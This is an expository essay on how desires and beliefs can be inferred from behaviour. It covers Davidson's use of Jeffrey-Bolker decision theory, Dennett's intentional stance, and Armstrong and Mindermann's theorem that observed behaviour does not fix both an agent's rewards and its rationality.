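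The rule also lets an observer compare the strength of a man's beliefs. Take two incompatible propositions, A and B, that he finds equally desirable, and a worse one, C, that is incompatible with both. If he thinks A more probable than B, he will prefer "A or C" to "B or C", because "A or C" is less likely to come true by way of C. If he is indifferent between the two disjunctions, he must think A and B equally probable. Bolker's axiom of impartiality requires this test to give the same answer whichever proposition is used as C, provided he does not find it exactly as desirable as A and B. As Broome admits, the axiom is hard to motivate without already assuming expected utility theory, which the axioms are meant to support.

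Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome a proposition would be as news, which can differ from how strongly a person would choose to make it true. Broome describes a woman who must act nicely or nastily while her twin, who thinks much as she does, faces the same choice. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one acts nastily, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. The woman would be pleased to learn that she is going to act nicely, since her twin probably will too, so acting nicely has the higher desirability. But whatever her twin does, she gets more by acting nastily, and most people think that a self-interested person should do that. Broome concludes that the theory is sound as an account of how people value prospects, even if it is faulty as an account of how they should decide. For Davidson, the example means that an interpreter can't always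 infer desirabilities from choices. If the woman chose to act nastily, an interpreter who did so would wrongly conclude that acting nastily had the higher desirability for her.

### From preferences to a language

To work out what a speaker means, an interpreter also needs to know his degrees of belief. If he becomes more confident of one sentence whenever he becomes more confident of another, she has a clue to how their meanings are related. In Davidson's example, if she has tentatively taken one sentence to mean that there is a patter on the roof and another to mean that it is raining, the first ought to make the second more probable. But decision theorists find degrees of belief by asking people to choose among options described in words, which takes the meanings of those words for granted. Davidson concluded that the interpreter could not finish working out either the meanings or the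 degrees of belief before starting on the other.

Davidson proposed that the interpreter begin with a single kind of fact, that the speaker would rather have one sentence true than another. This preference depends on what the speaker takes the sentences to mean, what he believes and what he values, but the interpreter can detect it without knowing any of these. Davidson claimed only that this starting point does not assume what the interpreter wants to find out. "Prefers true" is still a psychological notion, and he did not claim to reduce the mind to behaviour.

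Her first task is to identify a logical connective. By the averaging rule, the desirability of a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" is an average of the desirability of rain and the desirability of no rain. A tautology is therefore never better than both a sentence and its negation, or worse than both. Davidson, like Jeffrey, set the desirability of a tautology at 0, so that good news has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one. If a successful harvest would be good news, for example, a failed harvest cannot also be good news.

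This gives the interpreter a pattern to look for. Logicians use a connective called the Sheffer stroke, written "|", which means "not both". So "s | s" amounts to "not s", and "t | (t | t)" means that t and "not t" are not both true, which is a tautology. Suppose the interpreter tries reading one of the speaker's unknown connectives as the stroke. If the speaker prefers a sentence s to the supposed tautology, he should not also prefer "s | s" to it, and if he prefers the supposed tautology to s, he should not also prefer it to "s | s". Davidson held that the connective must be the stroke if the speaker keeps to this pattern for every sentence and does not rank all the sentences of the form "s | s" alike. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" (in its simplest logical use) from the stroke alone, so the interpreter can then find the rest of the speaker's logical vocabulary.

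Next she turns to his degrees of belief. Since a tautology has desirability 0, the averaging rule gives

P(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s) / des(not s)).

If a good harvest has desirability 1 and a bad one −1, he thinks them equally likely. If the bad one has desirability −3 instead, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1/3), so he is 0.75 confident of a good one. A man who confidently expects a good harvest would be only slightly pleased to hear that it had succeeded, but shocked to hear that it had failed. The interpreter observes only his rankings, not these numbers, but the rankings can show which of two things he thinks more probable. If he would welcome two pieces of good news equally, but would mind less if the first were false than if the second were, he must think the first less probable. With enough sentences to compare, she can place all of them on scales of probability and desirability.

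She has still not translated a complete sentence. To do that, she looks at how the speaker's confidence in some sentences is related to his confidence in others. For example, if he is confident of a sentence of the form "*a* = *b*" and of one that says something about *a*, he should also be confident of the sentence that says the same thing about *b*. This pattern helps her find his sign for identity. She then matches sentences such as "The coffee is ready" with the events around him that raise or lower his confidence in them. Last, she interprets sentences about things neither of them can observe by seeing what he counts as evidence for those sentences. At these later stages she relies on charity. Davidson did not think that anyone learns a language like this, and he called the procedure a conceptual exercise.

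### Kanger's corrections

Davidson took three attempts to find a connective that an interpreter could identify from preferences. Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* traces how the Swedish logician Stig Kanger helped Davidson reach the version that uses the Sheffer stroke.

In the essay as first published, Davidson tried to identify the connective "neither … nor" by testing whether a speaker prefers p to q exactly when he prefers "not q" to "not p". This test can fail when p and q differ in probability. Suppose a man has a 0.1 chance of winning a raffle and thinks that fine weather tomorrow is as likely as not. Winning has desirability 9 and losing −1, while fine weather has desirability 2 and bad weather −2. He would rather hear that he has won than that tomorrow will be fine, but he would also rather hear that he has lost than that the weather will be bad, since he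 expected to lose anyway. Davidson knew that his rule needed some restriction, and he hoped to confine it to probabilistically independent sentences, where the truth of one does not affect the probability of the other. That restriction would not exclude this case, because the raffle and the weather can be independent. Rabinowicz adds that even if the test worked, it could not distinguish "neither … nor" from "not both", because joining a sentence to itself with either connective produces its negation.

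In a lecture in Oslo in 1979, Davidson tried using "either … or … but not both". He assumed that if a speaker prefers p to q, this compound must rank somewhere between them, but Kanger showed him that it need not. Suppose a traveller will go to exactly one of Cork, Derry and Ennis, thinks them equally likely, and values them at 0, 2 and 3. "Cork or Derry" then has desirability 1, and "Cork or Ennis" has desirability 1.5. The compound of these two sentences is true only if he goes to Derry or Ennis, so its desirability is 2.5, higher than either. Davidson's assumption holds when the two sentences are incompatible, but here both are true if he goes to Cork.

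Kanger published a paradox about the same assumption in 1980. If the compound always ranks between A and B, one can prove that it ranks level with one of them. But exactly one of A and B is true whenever exactly one of "not A" and "not B" is true, so the compound must also rank level with "not A" or "not B". So at least two of the four sentences A, B, "not A" and "not B" must be equally desirable. Rational preference does not seem to require this, and in the traveller's case the four desirabilities are all different, at 1, 1.5, 3 and 2.

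Davidson introduced the Sheffer stroke in lectures at Uppsala in 1980 and used it from then on. Rabinowicz found that the test was still incomplete, because Jeffrey's ranking excludes contradictions. If the unknown connective meant "neither … nor", the supposed tautology "t | (t | t)" would be a contradiction, and the speaker would pass the test only because there was nothing to compare. The interpreter can rule this out by checking that the supposed tautology appears in the speaker's ranking. It is harder to rule out a connective that means "it is impossible that both" or "it is improbable that both". Rabinowicz suggests that the interpreter could do so if she also knew which sentences the speaker holds true and which he holds false. This would still assume no knowledge of meanings, though Davidson preferred to rely on preferences alone.

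The test also risks circularity. It works only if the speaker ranks sentences by expected utility, and he might rank them in some other way, such as by the worst thing that could happen if each were true. The interpreter can check this only after she has identified his connectives, because Jeffrey's constraints apply to sentences containing "or" and "not". Rabinowicz answers on Davidson's behalf that she can guess, carry on, and see whether the speaker's other preferences make sense. This reply is reasonable, and Davidson had said something similar about her judgments of what a speaker prefers, namely that if she gets them wrong, the theory will yield nothing intelligible. But she then can't confirm any step until she can confirm the whole interpretation.

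### Too few sentences

Rabinowicz's more serious objection concerns the step from preferences to numbers. Bolker proved that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist for preferences over propositions that meet two conditions. The propositions must be atomless, meaning that for every consistent proposition there is a more specific consistent one. They must also be complete, meaning roughly that any set of propositions, even an infinite one, has a single proposition equivalent to all of them together.

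The sentences of a language cannot be both complete and atomless. They are finite strings of words, so someone could in principle list them one after another. Suppose the language has infinitely many simple sentences, and for each one we choose either the sentence or its negation. If the language were complete, it would have one sentence equivalent to all these choices together. That sentence would settle every simple question, so nobody could make it more specific without contradicting it, and the language would not be atomless. A language with only finitely many simple sentences is not atomless either.

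Rabinowicz writes that Davidson's project is therefore "doomed from the start", but he then considers a weaker version, in which the interpreter finds probabilities and desirabilities only approximately. Davidson seems to need only this weaker version. Bolker's conditions guarantee that the numbers exist, but a speaker's preferences among sentences may fit such numbers even when the conditions fail. However, Davidson lacks a proof that a rational speaker with an ordinary language will always have preferences that determine the numbers approximately. Rabinowicz notes that such a proof would not be trivial and that Davidson never discussed the problem.

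### One ranking, several sets of beliefs

Even if the interpreter had every proposition that Bolker's theorem requires and the speaker were perfectly rational, his preferences would usually not determine his beliefs. Suppose a farmer thinks that tomorrow will be either fine or wet, and would welcome fine weather. These two descriptions of him produce the same ranking:

| Description | Weather | Probability | Desirability | Probability × desirability |
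|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | Fine | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Even odds | Wet | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Optimist | Fine | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Optimist | Wet | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

On both descriptions, he prefers fine weather to a tautology and a tautology to wet weather. The descriptions also agree on more specific propositions. Suppose that, on the even-odds description, fine weather divides equally into a hot day with desirability 1.5 and a mild day with desirability 0.5. The optimist can give the hot day a probability of 0.4375 and a desirability of 6/7, and the mild day a probability of 0.3125 and a desirability of 0.4. His probabilities for fine weather still add up to 0.75, and he still ranks the hot day above the mild one. The interpreter can treat every other proposition in the same way. She multiplies its even-odds probability by its desirability, adds half of that product to the probability,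 and then sets the new desirability so that the product stays the same. This makes good news more probable and bad news less probable, lowers the desirability of both, and leaves the preference ranking unchanged.

Bolker proved a general theorem about this, which Broome sets out. Suppose that probabilities P and desirabilities U fit a person's ranking. Other probabilities P′ and desirabilities U′ fit it too if and only if there are four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that

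U′ = (*a*U + *b*) / (*c*U + *d*) and P′ = P × (*c*U + *d*).

The number *ad* − *bc* must be positive. *c*U + *d* must be positive for every proposition and equal to 1 for a tautology. In the farmer's case, *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1/2 and *d* = 1. In most other versions of decision theory, *c* is always 0, so the probabilities stay fixed and only the zero and the unit of the utility scale can change.

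The more extreme a person's desirabilities are, the less their probabilities can vary. With *b* = 0 and *d* = 1, the farmer's probability of fine weather becomes 0.5 × (1 + *c*). If all his desirabilities lay between −1 and 1, *c* could be any number between −1 and 1, and the probability of fine weather could be anything between 0 and 1. If his desirabilities ran from −4 to 4, *c* would have to lie between −1/4 and 1/4, and the probability between 0.375 and 0.625. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, explains that some people's preferences fix their probabilities uniquely. According to Broome, this happens when their desirabilities have no limit in either direction, but he adds that it is not clear what such preferences would be like. For everyone else, the ranking fixes the probability only of propositions that they find exactly as desirable as a tautology.

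Davidson welcomed this indeterminacy in decision theory because he expected the same kind in the interpretation of language, where he thought it no more troublesome than the choice between measuring weight in grams and in ounces. That comparison understates the problem in the farmer's case. Changing from grams to ounces doesn't change which of two sacks is heavier, but changing the description of the farmer can change which weather he thinks is more likely. On one description he thinks fine and wet weather equally likely, on the other he thinks fine weather three times as likely as wet, and setting *c* to −1/2 makes him think it only a third as likely.

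The choice of probabilities also affects meaning, because Davidson's interpreter learns what sentences mean partly from what the speaker treats as evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi proved that if two sentences are independent on one set of probabilities that fits a person's ranking, infinitely many other sets fit the ranking but make the sentences dependent. So the ranking alone may leave open whether a speaker counts one sentence as evidence for another. Levi suggested that the interpreter could narrow the choice by charity, using her own beliefs and values as a guide. Rabinowicz doubts that charity can help before she has interpreted any sentences, but he allows that she might revise the numbers later. She would then be relying on charity to settle the beliefs of someone whose preferences are already perfectly coherent.

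### Utilities that vary with the state

Bets give more information, which might be a reason to go back to them. The American statistician Leonard Savage used them in his 1954 theory, in which people choose among acts. Each act has a consequence in every possible state of the world, and its value is its expected utility. If a person's preferences meet Savage's axioms, only one set of probabilities fits those preferences, as long as each consequence has the same utility in every state.

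That last condition matters because, without it, the same bets can fit very different beliefs. Suppose a woman making small bets on the weather will pay up to 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. She may put the chance of rain at 0.2 and value money equally in all weathers. Or she may put it at 0.8 and value money only a sixteenth as much on a wet day as on a dry one, perhaps because she stays at home on wet days and has nothing to spend it on. If a unit of money is worth 0.25 to her on a wet day and 4 on a dry day, multiplying by her probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for rain and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for no rain, the same weights as in the first case. She will therefore accept and refuse the same small bets in both cases.

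The same adjustment works in general. An observer can replace a person's probabilities with any others that give no state a probability of zero, then multiply the utilities in each state by that state's old probability divided by its new one, and every act will keep the same value. This allows more freedom than the Bolker–Jeffrey transformation, which keeps the probabilities within limits set by the person's desirabilities.

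Savage's axioms do exclude some cases of this kind, because they require a person to rank consequences in the same order in every state. They rule out someone who prefers ice cream to soup in summer and soup to ice cream in winter. The woman who values money less on wet days meets this requirement, since she always prefers more money to less. Savage set her case aside by giving each consequence the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that this convention has no meaning in terms of choice, so no choice could refute it. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, set out axioms that allow utility to depend on events, and accepted that many sets of probabilities would then fit the same preferences. They offered an economic reason for selecting one of these sets, so the choices alone do not select it.

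Jeffrey did not need the convention, because "I win on a wet day" and "I win on a dry day" are different propositions in his theory, and each can have its own desirability. He therefore avoided an assumption about what people want, but preferences do not determine unique probabilities in his theory.

In both theories, an observer can derive from a person's preferences numbers that obey the rules for degrees of belief, but he needs a further argument to show that they measure how confident the person is. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* makes this point even about theorems that yield a unique probability function. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey had already replaced his earlier psychological reading of these probabilities, taking them instead to express a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Davidson needs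 more than consistency, because his interpreter uses the numbers to work out what the speaker thinks the world is like.

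## Dennett: desires as what the intentional stance predicts with

Davidson's interpreter wants to understand a speaker, whereas Daniel Dennett began with someone who has the more modest aim of predicting what a thing will do next. *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour someone can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. "Intentional" is a technical term here for the way mental states are about things, and doesn't refer only to doing something on purpose. In *True Believers* (1981), reprinted in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being predictable in this way.

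### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose a woman is playing chess against a computer and wants to know how it will reply to her next move. She could measure the state of every component and use the laws of physics to calculate the machine's response to her keystrokes. Dennett called this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but the machine has far too many parts for anyone to track. People usually take the physical stance towards a computer only when it has broken down for some obvious reason, such as a flood.

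She could instead get hold of the program and follow its instructions, assuming that every part of the machine does its job. This is the design stance. Most people use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether the clock contains brass wheels or silicon chips. The design stance fails when something malfunctions. To predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do, one has to go back to physics.

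According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the computer had. This is the intentional stance. It assumes that the computer is well designed and working properly. The prediction also depends on what information the opponent ascribes to the computer. If the computer has the information that she can't see four moves ahead, its best move may be a trap that would be pointless against a stronger player. She may also be unable to predict its move, because several moves look equally good or because the computer is better than she is at finding good ones.

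Even when the intentional stance does not single out one move, it narrows the choice. Dennett estimated that only about half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit. If the computer always plays one of the best six of thirty legal moves, a random guess among those six will be right one time in six, compared with one in thirty for a random guess among all the legal moves.

The same person can take all three stances towards the same machine. She might take the intentional stance to play against it, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

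### From what an agent ought to want to what it will do

Dennett's procedure for taking the intentional stance has four steps. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes a version of the last three from another of Dennett's essays.

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Ascribe the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, its history and what it needs to know.
3. Ascribe the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the most practicable ways of meeting them.
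4. Predict that it will do whatever is rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires.

An agent ought, in a non-moral sense, to believe the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. A man at a party could easily find out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but he has no reason to care, so a predictor does not ascribe a belief about it. If he watched someone load a gun, though, few people would believe him if he said he did not know it was loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, and most of that explanation consists of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe that there is a snake on a bar stool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. Dennett guessed that his rule would account for more than nine-tenths of a person's beliefs, though he doubted that anyone could count them.

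The predictor starts by attributing to the agent desires for survival, the absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. These desires usually end a series of "why?" questions. She then adds desires for whatever the agent believes to be good for it, and for whatever it believes to be the best means to its other ends.

A mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese. To predict this, an observer ascribes to the mouse beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, a desire to eat and a desire to avoid danger, and assumes that it puts these together. Suppose she ascribes to it the beliefs that there is a cat on the left and that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. Unless she also assumes that it draws the conclusion, she has no reason to expect it to stay away from the cat. Dennett concluded that an observer who ascribes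 beliefs without presuming rationality cannot predict anything from them.

These rules help explain why the woman carried an umbrella. If she has heard a forecast that put the chance of rain at 0.2, the predictor assumes that she believes it. Presuming that she also acts rationally, the predictor concludes that a soaking must be more than five times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. This rules out the explanation that she expected rain and only mildly disliked it. The predictor can also rule out habit, but only by presuming that she was rational.

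Dennett knew that his rules for attributing beliefs and desires relied on each other, the same circularity that Chisholm and Geach had found in behaviourist definitions. He answered that evolution has designed people well enough that they generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have. He made the same point with an imaginary planet. However unlike humans its inhabitants are, if they evolved by natural selection, an explorer can find out what endangers and sustains them, work out which goals would help them survive and reproduce, and start predicting their behaviour.

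When a prediction about someone fails, people first revise the information they have ascribed to him, for instance by supposing that he did not hear the question. They may also change how important they think each goal is to him. They question his rationality as a whole only as a last resort. Stich thought that Dennett had an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality", but Dennett allowed predictors to start from perfect rationality and revise downwards. If they have to revise too far, they abandon the intentional stance. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant who has learned to manage a patient who compulsively resists every suggestion. The attendant relies on a known pattern of responses, and so takes something like the design stance.

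### Unusual desires and the role of speech

Attributing a bizarre or harmful desire, like attributing a false belief, requires a special explanation. If a man holds his hand over a candle flame, an observer looks for a bet, a vow or an audience before concluding that he wants pain.

Other desires are unusual only because they are very specific. One of Dennett's examples is a diner who wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could ascribe this desire to him without hearing him order the meal, and Dennett doubted that a creature without language could have it.

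Putting a desire into words can also make it more specific than it was. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans, and a waiter who replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer never wanted a particular number of beans, but if he had to name one, he would start to care about getting that number, because people like to stand by what they have said. Most questions about what someone wants are less absurd, and people answer them without noticing that they have committed to more than they had in mind. An observer who asks the woman to rate her dislike of rain from 1 to 10 may therefore get a figure that did not exist before the question. Dennett regarded what people freely say as the best evidence of their desires, but he warned that this evidence makes desires look too much like sentences stored in the head.

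What a person says can also conflict with the presumption that he is rational. If he contradicts himself, a listener can take him at his word and ascribe an irrational set of beliefs to him, or she can insist that he does not mean what he says. Dennett thought that neither choice was stable, and that the intentional stance provides no coherent description of such a person. Building a fixed allowance for error into the idea of belief does not help. If weak chess players make an average of three illegal moves a game without noticing, they are still playing ordinary chess badly rather than playing a version that permits three illegal moves.

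### The claim that this is all there is

In 1971 Dennett said only that people can predict some computers by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. Whether the computers really had them did not matter, because the predictions would be the same whatever one called the states. By 1981 he held the much stronger thesis that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. On this thesis, a system has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. For desires, this means the woman wants to stay dry if and only if the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour includes that desire.

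Nothing in her brain has to correspond to that one desire. Stich explains this with Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's. Sally computes quite differently and may differ from Mary in her response times and slips, but she performs the same actions in ordinary life. The desires that predict Mary's actions predict those of both robots equally well, so on Dennett's view all three have the same desires. Dennett thought some loose version of the theory that brains use a sentence-like code would turn out to be correct. But he treated this as a separate hypothesis, and held that its being false would cast no doubt on whether people have desires.

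### The lectern

An obvious objection to this thesis is that anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything. Dennett raised it himself in a lecture. Suppose the lectern in front of him believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett replied that the stance gives us no power to predict the lectern that we did not already have. Everyone knew that it would not move, and he had chosen the lectern's belief and desire to fit. The philosopher Mark Richard was not satisfied with this reply, and Dennett answered him in *Get Real* (1994) by putting more weight on the number of predictions. One successful prediction counts for almost nothing, but an observer who presumes that a person is rational can produce as many new predictions about him as she likes, and most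 of them will come true.

The difference shows up when circumstances change. If a man wants to stay in the lecture room because he thinks it is the centre of the civilised world, he will probably object when the porters try to move him to the cellar, and he may leave for Paris if someone convinces him that the centre is there. The lectern does not resist being moved or react to the news about Paris. Someone who attributes the same belief and desire to the lectern can say that it has not heard the news, or that it has come to admire the cellar, but has to invent each excuse after the event.

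The reply does not draw a sharp boundary. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best, and this helped Dennett understand how to protect his water pump. Gardeners in places with late spring storms can benefit from choosing apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. Dennett accepted that the stance works a little in such cases. Some computer scientists have since tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, which would put the lectern and the man at different points on a scale.

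### The Martians

If the lectern has no desires because people can predict it without ascribing any, then people would seem to have no desires from the point of view of anyone who could predict them by physics alone. Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett. He imagined Martians who understand human beings as easily as engineers understand a thermostat. They calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street and know the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without ascribing a belief or desire to anyone.

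Dennett answered that the Martians would still miss something that is objectively there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order with countless other movements and sounds, and the effect on the market would have been the same. These alternatives may have little in common physically, but they are all ways of ordering the shares, a category the Martians lack.

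Dennett then imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside the house and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate the route of the car and of everything that might hit it. At a junction five miles away, for example, the car avoids another vehicle only by slowing down. The Martian cannot understand how the human did so well with so little information.

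The Martians could make an enormous list of all the physical arrangements that would count as a husband driving home, and Dennett granted that it would predict just as well. But one could make an equally long list for "herbivore", and nobody concludes that there are no herbivores. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a complete physics would show that desires are only a convenience for people who do not know the physics. How well the intentional stance would work is a fact that does not depend on whether anyone chooses to take it, and Dennett discussed the status of such facts in a later essay, *Real Patterns* (1991). The reply is less effective against someone who grants that the pattern is real but thinks that a desire is whatever inside the person produces it. To answer that critic, Dennett needs his further claim that having a desire is nothing more than fitting the pattern.

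### The thermostat

A thermostat is about the simplest thing anyone might seriously apply the intentional stance to. On this view, it turns off the boiler when it believes that the room has reached the temperature it wants. Dennett partly accepted this description, but he noted that the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If an engineer connected it to different equipment, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it believes that something is too far one way or the other.

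Dennett then imagined engineers improving the device. They might give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that it is somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. They might also let it choose its own fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the same internal organisation could do fewer other jobs, and its states become harder to interpret as being about anything except the temperature of a room. Eventually only one interpretation is practical. There is "no magic moment" in this process at which the device starts to have real beliefs.

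In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett points out that a single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does. The switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, so we can explain the thermostat's behaviour without mentioning a goal of 68. This suggests a boundary that Dennett did not draw, where one could ascribe desires only to things whose behaviour has a unity that no single mechanism explains, such as an animal that gets food in many different ways.

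The computer scientist John McCarthy preferred to count the thermostat as a believer. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's essay appeared in print, he compared the thermostat to the number 1. Starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful would produce a worse theory of numbers. He also suspected that Dennett required too complete a set of attitudes, and that one can sometimes ascribe beliefs to a system without ascribing goals to it. If he was right, belief and desire depend on each other less in simple systems than in people.

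### How Dennett differs from Davidson

Davidson and Dennett both presumed that agents are largely rational, but Davidson's interpreter aims to understand what someone means and why his actions make sense to him, while Dennett's predictor only needs her forecasts to come true. Dennett wrote that anyone who ascribes beliefs and desires takes out a "loan of intelligence", because scientists must still explain that intelligence by finding mechanisms that behave intelligently without having any intelligence inside them. He called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it presupposes the rationality that psychologists are supposed to explain.

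To work out what an agent wants, Davidson's interpreter starts from her own values, while Dennett's predictor starts from the agent's biological needs. Dennett's predictor can therefore ascribe desires to creatures whose pleasures she could never share. But biological needs do little to explain why one person takes up chess and another the cello, and they would not lead her to expect so many people to want contraception. For desires like these, she has to rely on what people say and what she has seen them do.

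Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, doubt that evolution can support Dennett's rules. Natural selection can favour an animal without favouring every one of its traits, and a creature with mostly true beliefs may not always have the advantage. Even if it did, this would be a discovery about how animals developed. It would not show that a creature must have mostly true beliefs, or mostly want what is good for it, to have beliefs and desires at all. Dennett had also said that a system producing mostly false beliefs would not deserve to be called a belief system. Fodor and Lepore reply that we could then call its states "shmeliefs", which would be just like beliefs except that their definition does not require most of them to be true. They are right that evolution cannot establish such a requirement, but a predictor does not need one, because it is enough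 for her that animals usually want what they need.

Davidson and Dennett disagreed about whether a creature needs language to have desires. In *Thought and Talk* Davidson argued that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it has the idea that a belief might be mistaken, and that it can get this idea only by interpreting the speech of others. On this view a mouse has no beliefs and, since desires depend on beliefs, no desires either. Dennett ascribed both to mice and even, in a modest way, to clams. He thought that language gives people much more specific desires, but that they would have some desires without it.

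Dennett and Davidson differ on how gradually a mind can develop. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson considered an observer who can explain the path of a heat-seeking missile only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson wrote that the observer might be justified but would be wrong. Dennett puts the missile on the same scale as the thermostat, the mouse and the observer, though far below the observer. A child who cannot yet talk but reaches for her cup is already well up that scale. On Davidson's view, she does not yet want the cup, however reliably her parents can predict her reach.

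## The proof that behaviour does not divide uniquely into preferences and rationality

Davidson's interpreter and Dennett's predictor both assume that an agent is largely rational before they attribute any desires to it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without this assumption, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine both what the agent wants and how rational it is.

They were writing for computer scientists who work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually so that a machine can act on that person's behalf. Most existing methods assumed that people choose the best available action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and an observer who allows for these has to infer both the mistakes and the desires from the same behaviour.

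The theorem takes one line to prove. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, published at the 2018 NeurIPS machine learning conference, concerns the harder question of whether the observer can still work out the agent's preferences by favouring simple explanations. They proved part of their answer and argued for the rest.

### Planners and decompositions

Suppose a friend offers a woman cake, which she can eat or decline, and later she has to get home on foot or by bus. She eats the cake and walks. There are four possible policies, and hers is "eat, walk". A reward function R assigns a number to each of eating, declining, walking and taking the bus.

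A planner *p*, as before, turns any reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational one picks the action with the higher reward in each situation, but a planner can also be as foolish as one likes. If π is the woman's policy, a planner and a reward function are compatible with it when

*p*(R) = π.

The pair (*p*, R) is then a decomposition of her policy π. The observer sees only π and has to find a good decomposition of it.

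Armstrong and Mindermann make the interpreter's task as easy as they can by assuming that he already knows the agent's whole policy and how the environment works. A policy, as they define it, contains one definite action for each situation, but a situation can include everything that has happened so far, so a woman who eats cake only when she has skipped lunch still has a policy.

### Theorem 1

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function, and therefore for R.

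Suppose the woman detests cake and walking, so that eating the cake and walking home each have a reward of −1, while declining the cake and taking the bus each have a reward of 1. The planner that always returns "eat, walk" still has her eat the cake and walk home, so her behaviour is compatible with her detesting everything she does.

A companion result shows that if a planner can produce the policy π, some reward function makes it do so. The woman's behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never lead her to eat the cake and walk home, such as one that makes her decline cake no matter what she wants.

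The problem remains when we consider all possible planners, not only the peculiar one used in the proof. Suppose that each of the four rewards can only be −1, 0 or 1, which allows 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of all planners produce "eat, walk". If the observer regards every planner as equally likely, whatever the woman wants, then seeing her eat the cake and walk home does not change the probability of any reward function.

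To do better, he needs to treat some planners as more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of her policy, given a reward function, as

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, *p*) × P(*p*),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(*p*), which represents how likely people are to be rational or irrational in each possible way, he cannot calculate it. They see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

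Allowing for chance in people's choices does not remove the difficulty. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers data in which people repeatedly choose between two options. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one option equal the difference in reward, multiplied by how much attention the person pays to it, plus a default tendency to pick that option regardless of reward. Suppose a woman walks home rather than taking the bus on 73 per cent of days, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1. If her attention is also 1, her choices fit a reward difference of 1 in favour of walking with no default, but they fit equally well a reward difference of 1 in favour of the bus with a default of 2 towards walking. The paper proves that any rewards at all will fit such data if the defaults are free to vary, so more data of the same kind cannot help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement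 Learning* (2026) notes that even in standard economic models, where the decision rule is known, a policy does not determine the reward function without further restrictions.

### Five accounts of one woman

Armstrong and Mindermann use three decompositions that they call degenerate throughout their argument. The table lists these alongside a sensible account, in which the woman values her health but is weak in the presence of cake, and the same account with its signs reversed.

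| Account | Eat | Decline | Walk | Bus | How she chooses | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Eats and walks, whatever the rewards | None |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | None |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Eating and walking |
| Sensible account | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Adds 1.5 to eating cake, then takes the higher total | Eating |
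| Sign-reversed twin | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Subtracts 1.5 from eating cake, then takes the lower total | Walking |

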